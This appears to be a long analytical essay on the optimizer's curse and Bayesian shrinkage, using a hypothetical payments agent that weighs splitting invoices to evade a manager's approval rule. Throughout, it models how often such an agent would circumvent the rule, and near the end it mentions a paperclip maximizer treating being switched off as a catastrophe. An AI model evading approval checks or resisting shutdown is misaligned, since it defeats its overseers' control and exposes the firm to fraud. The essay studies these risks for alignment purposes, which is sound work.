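An agent usually has more experience with permitted plans than with forbidden ones. The payments agent has 100 days of records for the ordinary plan because the finance department wants it to follow that plan. It has few records of split payments, and perhaps none of forged approvals. It has to estimate the value of these plans from a model of how banks and people behave, and that model may be wrong in a situation the agent has never encountered.

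Circumvention also tends to provoke a response. If the agent sends a large invoice to the manager, she will handle it much as she handled earlier ones. If it splits the invoice to avoid her review, the outcome depends on whether anybody notices and whether they then ignore it, cancel the payments, or take the agent out of service. To estimate the plan's value, the agent has to predict how people will act when they are trying to stop it and may change their methods after each attempt.

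People often introduce a restriction because something went wrong before. The firm may have adopted its approval rule after a fraud that doesn't appear in the agent's data. Breaking the rule then risks harm that the agent doesn't know about. If the agent overlooks such harm every time, its estimates are biased as well as noisy. In the example with one circumvention plan, overlooking harm equivalent to three invoices a day would raise the average estimate for splitting to 101 and the chance that the agent splits invoices from 35% to 58%.

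This last reason applies only to bad consequences that affect the agent's own goal. Suppose the goal counts only the invoices settled by the end of today. If auditors fine the firm next March, the fine doesn't reduce the plan's true value to the agent, so ignoring it isn't an error in the estimate, even if the designers care a great deal about it. A narrow goal can therefore make circumvention easier to evaluate, because most of the hard-to-predict consequences don't count.

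Some circumvention plans are also easy to check. The bank's system may accept or reject a split payment within seconds, and if it accepts, the agent knows the invoice is settled. The permitted plan depends on when the manager reads her messages, and she may be in meetings all day, so its estimate is noisier. If the agent can undo a failed attempt without consequences, it can test many shortcuts and keep only those that work, so estimation errors have very little effect on which one it chooses.

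In such cases, selection for noise makes the agent more likely to stay within the restriction. Suppose the agent has one way to split invoices, truly worth 100 with a noise of 1. It also has ten permitted ways to get a large payment approved, such as writing to the manager, ringing her deputy or booking a time in her calendar. Each is truly worth 98, with a noise of 5 and an independent error. By the same calculation as before, the agent stays within the restriction about 98% of the time, even though splitting invoices would settle two more invoices a day.

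## When the gain is small compared with the error

In the last examples, the better plan was ahead by two invoices a day, but the argument from small gains also covers much smaller differences. Suppose splitting invoices would really settle 400.1 a day and the ordinary plan 400, a gain of one invoice every ten working days. The agent compares its estimates of the two plans, and the error in the difference between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one invoice a day.

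As before, the better plan looks better with probability Φ(g/s), where g is the true gain and s is the noise in the difference. This probability depends only on the ratio of the gain to the noise. Here the ratio is 0.1, so the probability is about 54%, slightly better than the agent would do by tossing a coin.

When splitting does look better, it usually looks much better than it is. The apparent gain on those occasions averages

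g + s × φ(g/s)/Φ(g/s) ≈ 0.84

which is more than eight times the true gain. If splitting were worse by 0.1 instead, the agent would still choose it 46% of the time, and the apparent gain would then average 0.76. Someone who saw only the apparent gain could hardly tell the two cases apart.

| True gain divided by noise | Chance that the better plan looks better | Average exaggeration of the gain when it does | Independent evaluations for a 95% chance |
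|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 16 times | 1,083 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 8.4 times | 271 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 4.4 times | 68 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.0 times | 11 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.3 times | 3 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.03 times | 1 |

In Smith and Winkler's simulation with three options, spacing the true values apart by 0.2 times the noise raises the chance of choosing the best one from 33% to only 42%.

### Errors of sign and magnitude

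Statisticians know both mistakes from small studies of weak effects. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a result that points the wrong way a Type S (sign) error, and one that overstates the effect a Type M (magnitude) error. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents had a girl as their first child, compared with 48% of the others. The 8-point difference has a standard error of 3.3 points, so it is statistically significant by the usual test.

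Earlier research on the sex of babies suggests that any true difference is well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction, and it would overstate the difference about eightfold on average. For a true difference of 0.1 points, those figures are 46% and 77-fold. Gelman and Carlin calculate that measuring a difference that small would take at least a million parents.

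They count these errors only among significant results, which usually means estimates about two standard errors or more from zero. A maximizer acts on any apparent gain above zero. If the payments agent required a significant result before leaving the ordinary plan, it would split invoices only about 3% of the time when the true gain is 0.1 and the noise is 1, and the few gains it acted on would look more than 20 times too large. A researcher with a weak result can decline to claim anything, but the agent has to pay the invoices either way. Unless it has some other reason to prefer the ordinary plan, it will split them on a 54% chance of being right.

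Gelman (2016) himself writes, in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, that he wouldn't typically use these measures directly, because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help with designing studies or interpreting results, and that testing against a minimum effect is better. Neither objection applies to the 54%, which involves no significance test.

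One of Gelman and Carlin's warnings does apply to the agent. They insist that a researcher take the likely size of an effect from outside evidence, because an estimate that stood out in a noisy study is probably too large. Suppose the true gain is 0.1, but the agent sees an apparent gain of 0.84 and uses that figure to work out how many evaluations it needs. It will conclude that four are enough for 95% reliability, when it needs 271.

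### How many evaluations would it take?

The figure of 271 comes from averaging. If the agent evaluates the difference n times with independent errors, the noise in the average falls to s/√n. It sees the right sign 95% of the time when g√n/s reaches 1.645, which gives

n = (1.645 × s/g)² = (1.645 × 10)² ≈ 271

Halving the gain quadruples the number.

Bechhofer found essentially this formula in 1954, in what statisticians call *ranking and selection*, the study of how to pick the best of several options from noisy samples. As Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain, he first had to deal with near-ties. If two options may be arbitrarily close, no fixed number of samples can guarantee a reliable choice. He therefore had the user name an *indifference zone*, δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. His procedure samples each option

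n = 2h²σ²/δ²

times, rounded up, where σ is the noise in one sample and h depends on the number of options and the reliability. For two plans and 95% reliability, h is 1.645. If each plan's estimate has a noise of 0.71, the noise in the difference is 1, and with δ = 0.1 the formula gives 271 evaluations of each plan.

A maximizer has no indifference zone. Machine-learning researchers study a version of the problem closer to this, called *best-arm identification*, in which an "arm" is an option, after the arms of slot machines. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, consider methods that must keep their promised reliability however small the gap turns out to be. For two options whose samples follow bell curves, they prove that the total number of samples must grow as

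2(σ₀ + σ₁)²/g² × ln(1/α)

as the permitted chance of error α shrinks. They also give a lower limit for any particular α. In the payments example with α = 5%, that limit is 848 evaluations on average, or 424 of each plan. An agent that doesn't know in advance that the gain is at least 0.1 needs more evidence than one that does.

The noisier plan also needs more of the evaluations. If the ordinary plan has a noise of 1 and the splitting plan a noise of 5, the agent learns fastest by spending five-sixths of its evaluations on splitting. Dividing them evenly would take 44% more evaluations to learn as much. This does no harm if an evaluation is a calculation. But if the agent can evaluate a plan only by following it for a day, it has to break the restriction on five test days out of six to find out whether it should split invoices.

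Repeated calculations, however, can't remove an error they all share, such as a wrong guess about the bank. If that guess alone adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the difference, and the true gain is 0.1, the agent has at most a Φ(0.1/0.5), or 58%, chance of seeing the right sign, no matter how many days it simulates. To do better, it needs new information about the bank.

### When checking is worth its price

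An agent that values its time may choose not to find out whether a small gain is real. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study when an agent should stop deliberating and act. They compare the cost of one more computation with the *value of perfect information*, which is how much better the agent would expect to do if it could learn the true values of its options without cost. They prove that an agent that deliberates optimally performs, on average, no more computations than this value divided by the cost of each computation.

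Suppose the agent thinks splitting is equally likely to be 0.1 invoices better or 0.1 worse. With perfect information it would gain 0.1 half of the time and nothing the other half, so the information is worth 0.05 invoices. If each evaluation takes computing time worth 0.002 invoices, the agent should make at most 25 evaluations on average. If it has to choose the number of evaluations in advance, the best number is one, which leaves it with the original 54%.

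This changes if the agent makes the choice once and keeps to it. Over 250 working days, perfect information is worth 12.5 invoices, and the best fixed number of evaluations is nearly 500. The agent would then choose correctly almost 99% of the time. A small gain from a standing policy, such as splitting every large invoice, may therefore deserve careful checking, even though one from a single payment deserves almost none.

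Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, make a similar case for business decisions. They question demanding the same reliability whether an observation costs a hundredth of a cent or 100,000 dollars, and propose minimizing the cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong choice. Few people would object when a firm is choosing between two factory layouts, because the firm pays both costs. But the payments agent counts only the costs its goal covers, so it may have no reason to check further for the finance department's sake.

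### Plans that differ in one step

A maximizer can sometimes detect a small gain even when its estimate of each plan is noisy. Detection depends on the noise in the difference between the two estimates, which can be far smaller than the noise in either one.

In the first example, the agent could settle 400 invoices with the ordinary plan or 401 by splitting. The two plans handle the small invoices the same way and differ only in what they do with two large ones. If the agent overestimates how many small invoices will arrive with the right paperwork, both estimates are too high by the same amount, and the error cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other.

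If ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, the noise in the difference is

s = √(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁)

Suppose each estimate has a noise of 5 and the true gain is 1 invoice.

| Correlation between the errors | Noise in the difference | Chance that the agent sees the gain | Evaluations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 56% | 136 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 58% | 68 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 67% | 14 |
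| 0.99 | 0.7 | 92% | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the agent also gets the size of the gain nearly right. When splitting looks better, the apparent gain averages 1.1 invoices, compared with 6.0 when the errors are independent. The agent may have only a vague idea of how many invoices it will settle today but still estimate quite accurately how many more it will settle by splitting two of them, which is one.

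An agent can arrange for errors to cancel. People who compare designs by computer simulation often use *common random numbers*, running every design through the same random events. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) describes each set of events as a scenario and notes that comparisons become more efficient when the designs' results rise and fall together. The payments agent could simulate a day with a particular pile of invoices and set of meetings in the manager's calendar, and try both plans on it. This takes no more computation than simulating a different day for each plan.

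This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that estimation errors will make small gains irrelevant. Many ways around a restriction are the permitted plan with one step removed or replaced. When the designers block one, the next will closely resemble it, according to Arbital's nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, and so will probably also share most of its steps with the permitted plan. For such plans, the original argument from small gains works much as people usually state it.

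The remaining errors come from the step that differs, which may be the hardest step to predict. Suppose the two plans share an error of 5, but the agent's guess about what happens after it splits an invoice adds an independent error of 5 to the splitting plan alone. The noise in the difference is then 5, and the agent would estimate a true gain of 1 as positive only 58% of the time, however many other steps the plans share. So an agent can easily judge a shortcut with an immediate and familiar result, such as skipping a form that nobody reads, but will have trouble when the shortcut's value depends on whether an auditor notices. An agent with many such shortcuts to choose from is also more likely to overrate one of them.

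### What a mistake about a tiny gain costs

When a gain is tiny, the agent often gets its sign wrong but loses very little. If splitting is truly 0.1 invoices a day worse and the noise in the difference is 1, the agent chooses it 46% of the time and loses 0.1 invoices each time. Its average loss is 0.046 invoices a day, or about one a month. For a given amount of noise, the average loss is greatest when the true difference between the two plans is about three-quarters of the noise, and even then it is only 0.17 times the noise. As the true difference shrinks towards zero, the agent chooses the worse plan nearly half the time, but its average loss also shrinks towards zero.

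The finance department's loss doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose one large invoice in 500 is a forgery that the manager would have caught. An agent that splits two 12,000-dollar invoices a day then pays fraudsters an average of 48 dollars a day, and it counts each forged invoice as settled. The department loses that money whether the agent gains or loses a tenth of an invoice by splitting. This is a mild example, since some restrictions exist to prevent irreversible harm.

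The designers care how often the agent gets around the restriction, and noise can raise or lower that rate. An agent with perfect estimates would split invoices every time if the true gain were 0.1 and never if it were −0.1. With a noise of 1, it would split them 54% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. Noise therefore gives the designers some accidental protection when circumvention is slightly profitable, but removes nearly half their protection when it is slightly unprofitable. If they have worked to make it unprofitable, for example by having the bank cancel split payments, they will notice the loss of protection.

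They can compensate by making circumvention worse by a wider margin. To keep the agent from choosing a particular circumvention plan more than 1% of the time, they have to make its true value lower than the ordinary plan's by 2.33 times the noise in the estimated difference between the two. If both estimates have a noise of 5 and their errors are independent, the margin is more than 16 invoices a day. For a near-copy of the ordinary plan, where the errors have a correlation of 0.99, the margin is only 1.6, because the agent can detect small losses as accurately as small gains.

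## What Bayesian shrinkage does to an apparent gain

So far the agent has used its estimates without adjusting them. But it may also know what plans of a given kind are usually worth. If payment plans hardly ever settle more than 104 invoices a day, and a rough calculation gives 115 for one plan, that estimate is probably too high. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

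### The shrinkage rule

Suppose the true values of payment plans follow a bell curve with mean θ and standard deviation τ, and the errors in the agent's estimates follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent estimates one plan's value at m. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is truly worth μ is proportional to how common such plans are, multiplied by how often a plan worth μ would produce the estimate m:

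exp(−(μ − θ)²/2τ²) × exp(−(m − μ)²/2σ²)

This product is also a bell curve in μ, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(μ − θ)/τ² = (m − μ)/σ²

and solving for μ gives the *posterior mean*, which is the average true value of plans with this estimate:

posterior mean = θ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (m − θ)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between plans. If the noise is as large as those differences, the agent keeps half the distance between the estimate and the prior mean. Walters notes in *Empirical Bayes Methods* that the formula is still the best straight-line prediction of the true value even if the true values don't follow a bell curve.

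### A gain of one invoice

Suppose payment plans at the smaller firm have a prior mean of 100 invoices a day and τ is 2. The agent estimates the ordinary plan at 101, with a noise of 1, and splitting invoices at 102, an apparent gain of one invoice a day.

The ordinary plan's estimate gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so its posterior mean is 100.8. If the estimate for splitting also has a noise of 1, its posterior mean is 101.6. The gain shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but splitting is still ahead. If the estimate for splitting has a noise of 5, its weight is 4/(4 + 25), or about 0.14, and its posterior mean falls to 100.3, behind the ordinary plan.

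| Noise in the estimate for splitting | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean for splitting | Gain over the ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 101.6 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 101.0 | +0.2 |
| 2.45 | 0.40 | 100.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 100.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 100.3 | −0.5 |

The two plans tie when the weight on the estimate for splitting is 0.4, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The weight is 0.4 when the noise is √6, or about 2.45.

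Shrinkage can also favour the noisier plan. Suppose that in a bad month the agent estimates the ordinary plan at 98 with a noise of 1, and splitting at 97 with a noise of 5. The posterior means are 98.4 and 99.6, so splitting now looks better by 1.2 invoices despite its lower estimate. This happens because the agent has good evidence that the ordinary plan is below average and very little evidence about splitting. Shrinkage therefore protects a restriction from noisy estimates only when the permitted plan looks better than the prior mean for circumvention plans.

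That prior mean can differ from the one for permitted plans. Ways around the approval rule might be worth less on average, since banks query them and suppliers get confused. If the agent knows this, the same estimate of 102 leads to a lower posterior mean.

| Prior mean for circumvention plans | Posterior mean, noise of 1 | Posterior mean, noise of 5 | Noise at which splitting ties with the ordinary plan |
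|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101.6 | 100.3 | 2.45 |
| 98 | 101.2 | 98.6 | 1.31 |
| 96 | 100.8 | 96.8 | 1.00 |
| 94 | 100.4 | 95.1 | 0.84 |

Lowering the prior mean by two invoices lowers the shrunken estimate by only 0.4 invoices for a precisely estimated plan, but by 1.7 for a noisy one. In the earlier example, the agent chose one of the ten circumvention plans 98% of the time, although each was truly worth 98. With the correct prior for those plans, a mean of 98 and a τ of zero, it would give their estimates no weight and would never choose one over an ordinary plan it knew to be worth about 100.

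### Why the disappointment goes away

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that shrinkage only produces new estimates. The agent still picks the option with the highest estimate, so it seems the curse should return.

The optimizer's curse doesn't return if the prior is correct. In a long record of days, there will be some on which the agent estimated the ordinary plan at 101 and splitting at 102, with noises of 1 and 5. The agent chose the ordinary plan on all of those days, because its choice depends only on the estimates and their noise. The plan's true value varied from day to day but averaged 100.8, because the posterior mean is the average true value given those estimates. The same reasoning applies to any other combination of estimates, so the agent gets what it expects on average, both for each combination and overall.

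Smith and Winkler's theorem still holds, but it is about unbiased estimates, and posterior means are biased. With a noise of 1, a plan truly worth 104 has a posterior mean of 103.2 on average, and a plan truly worth 96 has one of 96.8. Posterior means are *calibrated*, however, meaning that among plans with a posterior mean of 103, the true values average 103. Calibration prevents disappointment because the agent knows the estimates but not the true values when it chooses.

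The agent also chooses better. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short argument for this, which Smith and Winkler don't make explicitly. For any set of estimates, the plan with the highest posterior mean has the highest average true value, so an agent that always picks it does at least as well, on average, as one that picks the plan with the highest raw estimate.

The blog post also raises the question of how shrinkage can remove the curse when τ is enormous, since the weight on each estimate is then close to 1 and shrinkage does almost nothing. If plans really differ that much, the best one is usually far ahead, so errors rarely affect the choice. An agent that merely assumes a large τ when the plans are nearly equal will still be disappointed.

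### Does it matter how many plans the agent searched?

The shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of plans. If the agent estimates a plan at 110 with a noise of 5, its posterior mean is 101.4, whether the agent considered only that plan or picked it as the best of a thousand. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the overestimate grows with the number of options.

Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian's conclusion about a quantity is the same whether they chose that quantity in advance or because the data made it look interesting. Classical statistics requires a correction in the second case. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates the point with a laboratory that tests ten drugs and picks the one with the best result.

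Senn simulated 1,000 such experiments, with noise twice as large as the spread of the drugs' true effects. In half of them he picked one of the ten drugs at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest result. When he plotted true effects against results, the slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, compared with 0.2 from the formula. The winners had higher results, but for any given result, a winner had the same true effect on average as a drug picked at random.

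A longer search matters for the payments agent because it raises the highest estimate. With τ = 2, a noise of 5 and independent plans, the highest of ten estimates averages 108.3, which the formula reduces to 101.1. The highest of a thousand averages 117.4, which it reduces to 102.4. The average correction grows from about 7 invoices to 15, and the agent doesn't need to count its plans. In both cases, the chosen plan's true value matches its posterior mean on average.

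In a later post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains why the other nine drugs don't matter. Someone who can state the exact bell curve of true effects has as much information as if they had already tested thousands of drugs on enormous samples, so nine more small experiments add almost nothing.

He also describes a case where selection does matter. Suppose a laboratory tests one drug 200 times, splits the results at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. A Bayesian has to allow for that selection. If the payments agent simulates the same splitting plan ten times, with a noise of 5 each time, and keeps the highest result, that result will be about 7.7 invoices too high on average. Shrinking it as if it were a single estimate would correct too little. The agent should average all ten results, which reduces the noise to 1.6, and then shrink the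 average.

García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, distinguishes the same two situations in general terms. In the first, each new attempt has a new true value and a new estimate, and the usual posterior is correct. In the second, the true value stays fixed while someone draws new data until the result passes a threshold, and the posterior needs an adjustment. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) simulated the first situation and found that 95.3% of the selected cases fell within their 95% Bayesian intervals. An agent that thinks of new plans until one beats the ordinary plan is in the first situation, and one that re-evaluates a single plan until it wins is in the second.

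### Real gains that remain

If two plans have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage multiplies the apparent gain of one over the other by a positive fraction. If that fraction is 0.8, an apparent gain of 0.01 invoices from getting around a restriction becomes 0.008, and a maximizer still acts on it. Shrinkage therefore doesn't give the agent a minimum gain below which it leaves the restriction alone.

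If the estimate for the circumvention plan, splitting, is noisier, with a noise of 5, it has to reach a threshold of 105.8 before the plan's posterior mean exceeds the ordinary plan's 100.8. A single circumvention plan passes this threshold about 14% of the time. If the agent finds ten such plans, with independent true values and independent errors, at least one passes about 78% of the time. An agent that took its estimates at face value would choose one of the ten 99.6% of the time.

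When the corrected agent gets around the rule, the apparent gain averages 8.4 invoices and the gain in posterior means averages 0.5. The 7.9 invoices that shrinkage removes were illusory. The remaining 0.5 is a real average gain, which is enough for a maximizer to get around the rule. The correction benefits the finance department more than the agent, because the corrected agent settles only about 0.04 more invoices a day than the uncorrected one but breaks the rule noticeably less often.

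Shrinkage gives even less protection when a plan is nearly identical to the ordinary one, because most of the errors in the two estimates cancel when the plans are compared. Suppose the agent knows that skipping a step loses one invoice on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across steps, but estimates that skipping this particular step gains one. If the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7, the gain after shrinkage is still about 0.8, because the agent's good evidence that this shortcut works outweighs its pessimistic prior about shortcuts in general.

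### Where the prior comes from

The agent could learn the prior from a record of plans whose true values it knows well, but more often it has to use the same noisy estimates that it wants to correct. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior's mean and spread from those estimates and then apply the shrinkage formula. In the version that Walters describes, the prior mean is the average of the estimates. The estimate of τ² is the average squared distance from that mean, minus the part that noise alone would produce.

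The commenter who proposed the boxes of gold coins also supplied numbers to try this with. One box has exactly 50 coins and is labelled 50. Nine others have labels distorted by twenty-sided dice: 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60. The nine labels average 48.6, and their mean squared distance from that average is 63.6. The dice alone would produce 66.5 on average, so there is no sign that the nine boxes differ. The estimate of τ² is therefore zero, the estimate for every noisy box shrinks to 48.6, and the box with 50 coins is the best choice. Each of the other nine actually contained 45 coins.

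It may seem suspicious to use the other boxes when judging one of them. A result from 1961 by Willard James and Charles Stein shows that this can help even without any assumption about where the true values come from. Take n estimates with a noise of 1, and multiply each of them by

1 − (n − 2)/(sum of the squared estimates)

The James–Stein rule pulls every estimate towards zero. Gu explains in *Empirical Bayes Methods* that, with three or more estimates, the rule always lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. If all the true values are zero, it cuts the average squared error of ten estimates to at most a fifth of what it was. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later interpreted the rule as Bayesian shrinkage with a prior learned from the data. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for a particular plan may get worse. The rule multiplies every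 estimate by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change as long as that number is positive.

*Hierarchical Bayes* methods treat the prior's mean as uncertain and give it its own prior. Smith and Winkler suggest this for decision makers who don't know the prior mean. It shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of an initial guess and the average of the estimates. Senn uses the same approach to bring the other nine drugs back into the calculation. Drugs with a similar chemical structure form a class, and poor results from the rest of the class are evidence against the winner.

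Suppose the agent has ten circumvention plans, each estimated with a noise of 1. Their prior mean is still 100 and their total prior variance is still 4, but half of that variance now comes from uncertainty about how well circumvention works in general. The best plan has an estimate of 102. If the other nine average 96, its posterior mean is about 100.3, which is lower than the ordinary plan's 100.8. If the other nine average 102, its posterior mean is 101.9, which is higher than the 101.6 it would have alone. The agent therefore has reason to doubt a circumvention plan that looks good when many others look bad, and more reason to trust it when the others look good too.

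### Which plans are similar enough?

To use any of these methods, the agent has to decide which plans to group together. Splitting an invoice could be grouped with other ways to make a payment, other ways to avoid approval, or other uses of the bank's same-day transfers. These groups may have prior means of 100, 96 and 103, so the ranking of plans can depend on which group the agent uses. This is the *reference class* problem. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), a study of an empirical Bayes correction from 1956, covers this problem under the name "relevance".

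Adding levels to the hierarchy helps somewhat. The agent can group plans to split payments under approval workarounds, and those under payment plans, then estimate from the data how much each group matters. But each level needs its own prior. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, estimates that it would take dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of known drug effects to plot the bell curve that a statistician simply assumes. The payments agent has few records of circumvention, so it has the least data about the plans for which it most needs a prior.

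In a remark published with Senn's 2013 post, Dawid warned that selection can greatly increase the influence of the prior. In the payments example, with a noise of 5, raising τ from 2 to 4 raises the posterior mean for an estimate of 101 by only a quarter of an invoice. For an estimate of 117.4, the average winner among a thousand plans, it raises the posterior mean from 102.4 to 106.8. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic for charities that face poorly understood uncertainty.

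They are more realistic when someone has run many similar experiments. Internet companies test thousands of small changes to their products and often use the same data to pick a change and to report its benefit, which tends to inflate the reported benefit. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of shrinkage reduced this bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and on experiments at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

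### An accurate value or a good choice

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for experiments in which a firm adopts the option with the best result, and it separates three quantities. Suppose the ordinary plan is worth 400 and splitting is worth 398, but the agent estimates them at 399 and 403 and chooses splitting. Its estimate is 5 above the true value of the plan it chose and 3 above the true value of the best plan. The first figure minus the second is always the *regret*, the value lost by choosing the wrong plan, which here is 2.

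In their main simulations, Berman and colleagues split 20 to 100 people equally between two options and repeated each experiment 20,000 times. When the options were equal or nearly so, *cross-fitting* gave the least biased value for the chosen option. This method uses half of the data to pick a winner and the other half to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When one option was much better, the uncorrected estimate was the least biased. The uncorrected estimate also gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed at all.

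Cross-fitting does worse on regret because each choice uses only half of the data. If the true gain equals the noise in the estimated difference, an agent picks the wrong plan 16% of the time when it uses all of its data and 24% of the time when it uses half.

Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments modelled on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, assuming that 82% of the variations had no effect. With only a few options, Bayesian shrinkage gave the lowest mean squared error. The uncorrected estimates again led to the lowest regret, for every number of options from two to ten.

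Each option in these simulations had the same number of people, so the estimates were about equally noisy and shrinkage could do little to improve their ranking. But the payments agent, for which splitting fell behind the ordinary plan, has 100 days of data for one plan and four for the other, so it needs shrinkage to choose well. A firm with evenly divided data mainly needs a correction for its budget.

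## Whether an agent could correct its own errors, and would

Shrinkage removes the illusory part of an apparent gain, but only for an agent that uses it and has a good prior. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that designers may not have to supply this correction. In his view, an AI capable enough to be dangerous would know about the optimizer's curse and guard against it, whatever its goal. An agent that wants paperclips has as much reason to avoid plans that turn out worse than expected as one that wants to help people. He expects that an agent built without this ability would notice the flaw and modify itself.

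Dearnaley proposes that the agent rank its plans by a *lower confidence bound*, a value that each plan will very probably exceed, instead of by their averages. The more plans it compares, the stricter the bound should be. Such an agent mostly keeps to plans like those it already understands, so it would avoid most untested ways around a restriction.

### A safe action and a gamble

In Dearnaley's example, an agent chooses between two actions. The agent is almost certain that action A is worth 1. The value of action B depends on which of two hypotheses is true. B is worth 10,000,002 under one, but under the other it is lethal and worth minus one billion. He puts the probability of the lethal hypothesis at about 1% and B's average value at about 1.98, so an agent that compares averages would choose B.

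At exactly 1%, however, the average is

0.99 × 10,000,002 − 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ −100,000

and nobody would need a special rule to reject B. The average is 1.98 only if the probability is 1/101, or odds of 100 to 1, which is presumably what he had in mind.

The slip supports his point that B's average is extremely sensitive to this probability. He is right that an error of one part in a billion could reverse the choice. Raising the probability of the lethal hypothesis by a billionth lowers B's average by about 1, just enough to put it below A.

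It is less clear that choosing A corrects an error. Suppose 1/101 is accurate, so that B is lethal in one of every 101 situations like this. An agent that always takes B then averages 1.98, as it expected, and one that always takes A gets 1. At a confidence level of 99.5%, B's lower bound is minus one billion, so an agent following Dearnaley's rule chooses A. But the rule favors A because B's possible values are so far apart, which makes the rule risk-averse. Many people would want an agent to be averse to lethal risks, but a maximizer is risk-neutral, so by its own standards it would give up 0.98 on average and gain nothing.

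Estimation error matters if 1/101 is a rough figure. If the agent's estimates of such probabilities are typically off by a tenth of a percentage point, its estimate of B's average will typically be off by about a million. An apparent gain of 0.98 is then almost no evidence that B is better, and the choice depends on the prior. Shrinkage also favours A if gambles like B have usually turned out worse than they looked, but it favours B if they have usually turned out better.

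### A penalty for noise

Dearnaley separates risk from error more carefully in a later essay, *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*. In it, the agent lowers each estimate by a multiple of its noise because it is choosing among many options, "not out of risk minimization". It subtracts twice the noise with about 40 options and five times the noise with 200,000. (Five is rather high if the errors follow a bell curve, since about two in 200,000 estimates would miss by more than 4.4 times the noise.) Only options with a realistic chance of being chosen count towards these totals, and options that share their errors count for less.

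The essay also says that this correction doesn't apply to a single bet that the agent can take or leave. The choice between A and B is such a bet, because the agent knows what A is worth. So by Dearnaley's later reasoning, his original example doesn't need a correction.

Even the later rule is more cautious than correcting errors requires. In the bad month described earlier, the payments agent estimated the ordinary plan at 98 with a noise of 1, and splitting invoices at 97 with a noise of 5. Subtracting twice the noise gives 96 and 87, so the agent keeps the ordinary plan. Shrinkage gave 98.4 and 99.6, so if the prior is right, the agent gives up an average of 1.2 invoices a day by applying the penalty. Unlike shrinkage, the penalty lowers every noisy estimate, even one that is already below the prior mean.

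This extra caution benefits the finance department. In the earlier example, the agent had ten noisy ways around the approval rule, each actually two invoices worse than the ordinary plan, and it got around the rule about 98% of the time. Subtracting twice the noise from every estimate lowers that to about 22%. If the ten plans were actually two invoices better, the same penalty would lower the rate from almost 100% to about 70%. The penalty therefore gives the rule some protection even when getting around it would settle more invoices, but the agent then settles fewer. An agent that cares only about settling invoices, and trusts its prior, has a reason to replace the penalty with shrinkage.

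Caution can also lead an agent to resist a restriction. Dearnaley notes that a paperclip maximizer would consider it a catastrophe to go extinct or to accidentally build a smarter successor that prefers thumbtacks. For such an agent, letting people switch it off may be the plan with the uncertain and possibly terrible result.

### Evidence from one's own conclusions

Alex Turner has suggested a kind of self-distrust that doesn't depend on the noise in any particular estimate. In his analogy, someone who runs a country thinks they could help many more people if they made all the rules. Even if they see nothing wrong with their reasoning, they should refrain, because people who have reasoned this way in the past have usually done terrible harm. This is the *outside view*, which judges a conclusion by how similar conclusions have turned out.

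Turner thinks this is a significant part of *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He imagines an assistant that is about to wipe its boss's computer because it is sure the boss wants this. Before acting, it simulates its own reasoning with many invented bosses, whose preferences it knows because it made them up. It then counts how often the boss wanted the computer wiped in the simulations where it decided to wipe it.

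Suppose the payments agent simulates 1,000 finance departments, and getting around the approval rule would serve 50 of them. The agent recognizes 45 of these, but it also wrongly decides to get around the rule in 95 of the other 950 cases. Its reasoning is right 90% of the time in both groups, yet only 45 of its 140 decisions to get around the rule are right, or 32%. If a right decision gains one invoice and a wrong one loses one, each decision to get around the rule loses about 0.36 invoices on average.

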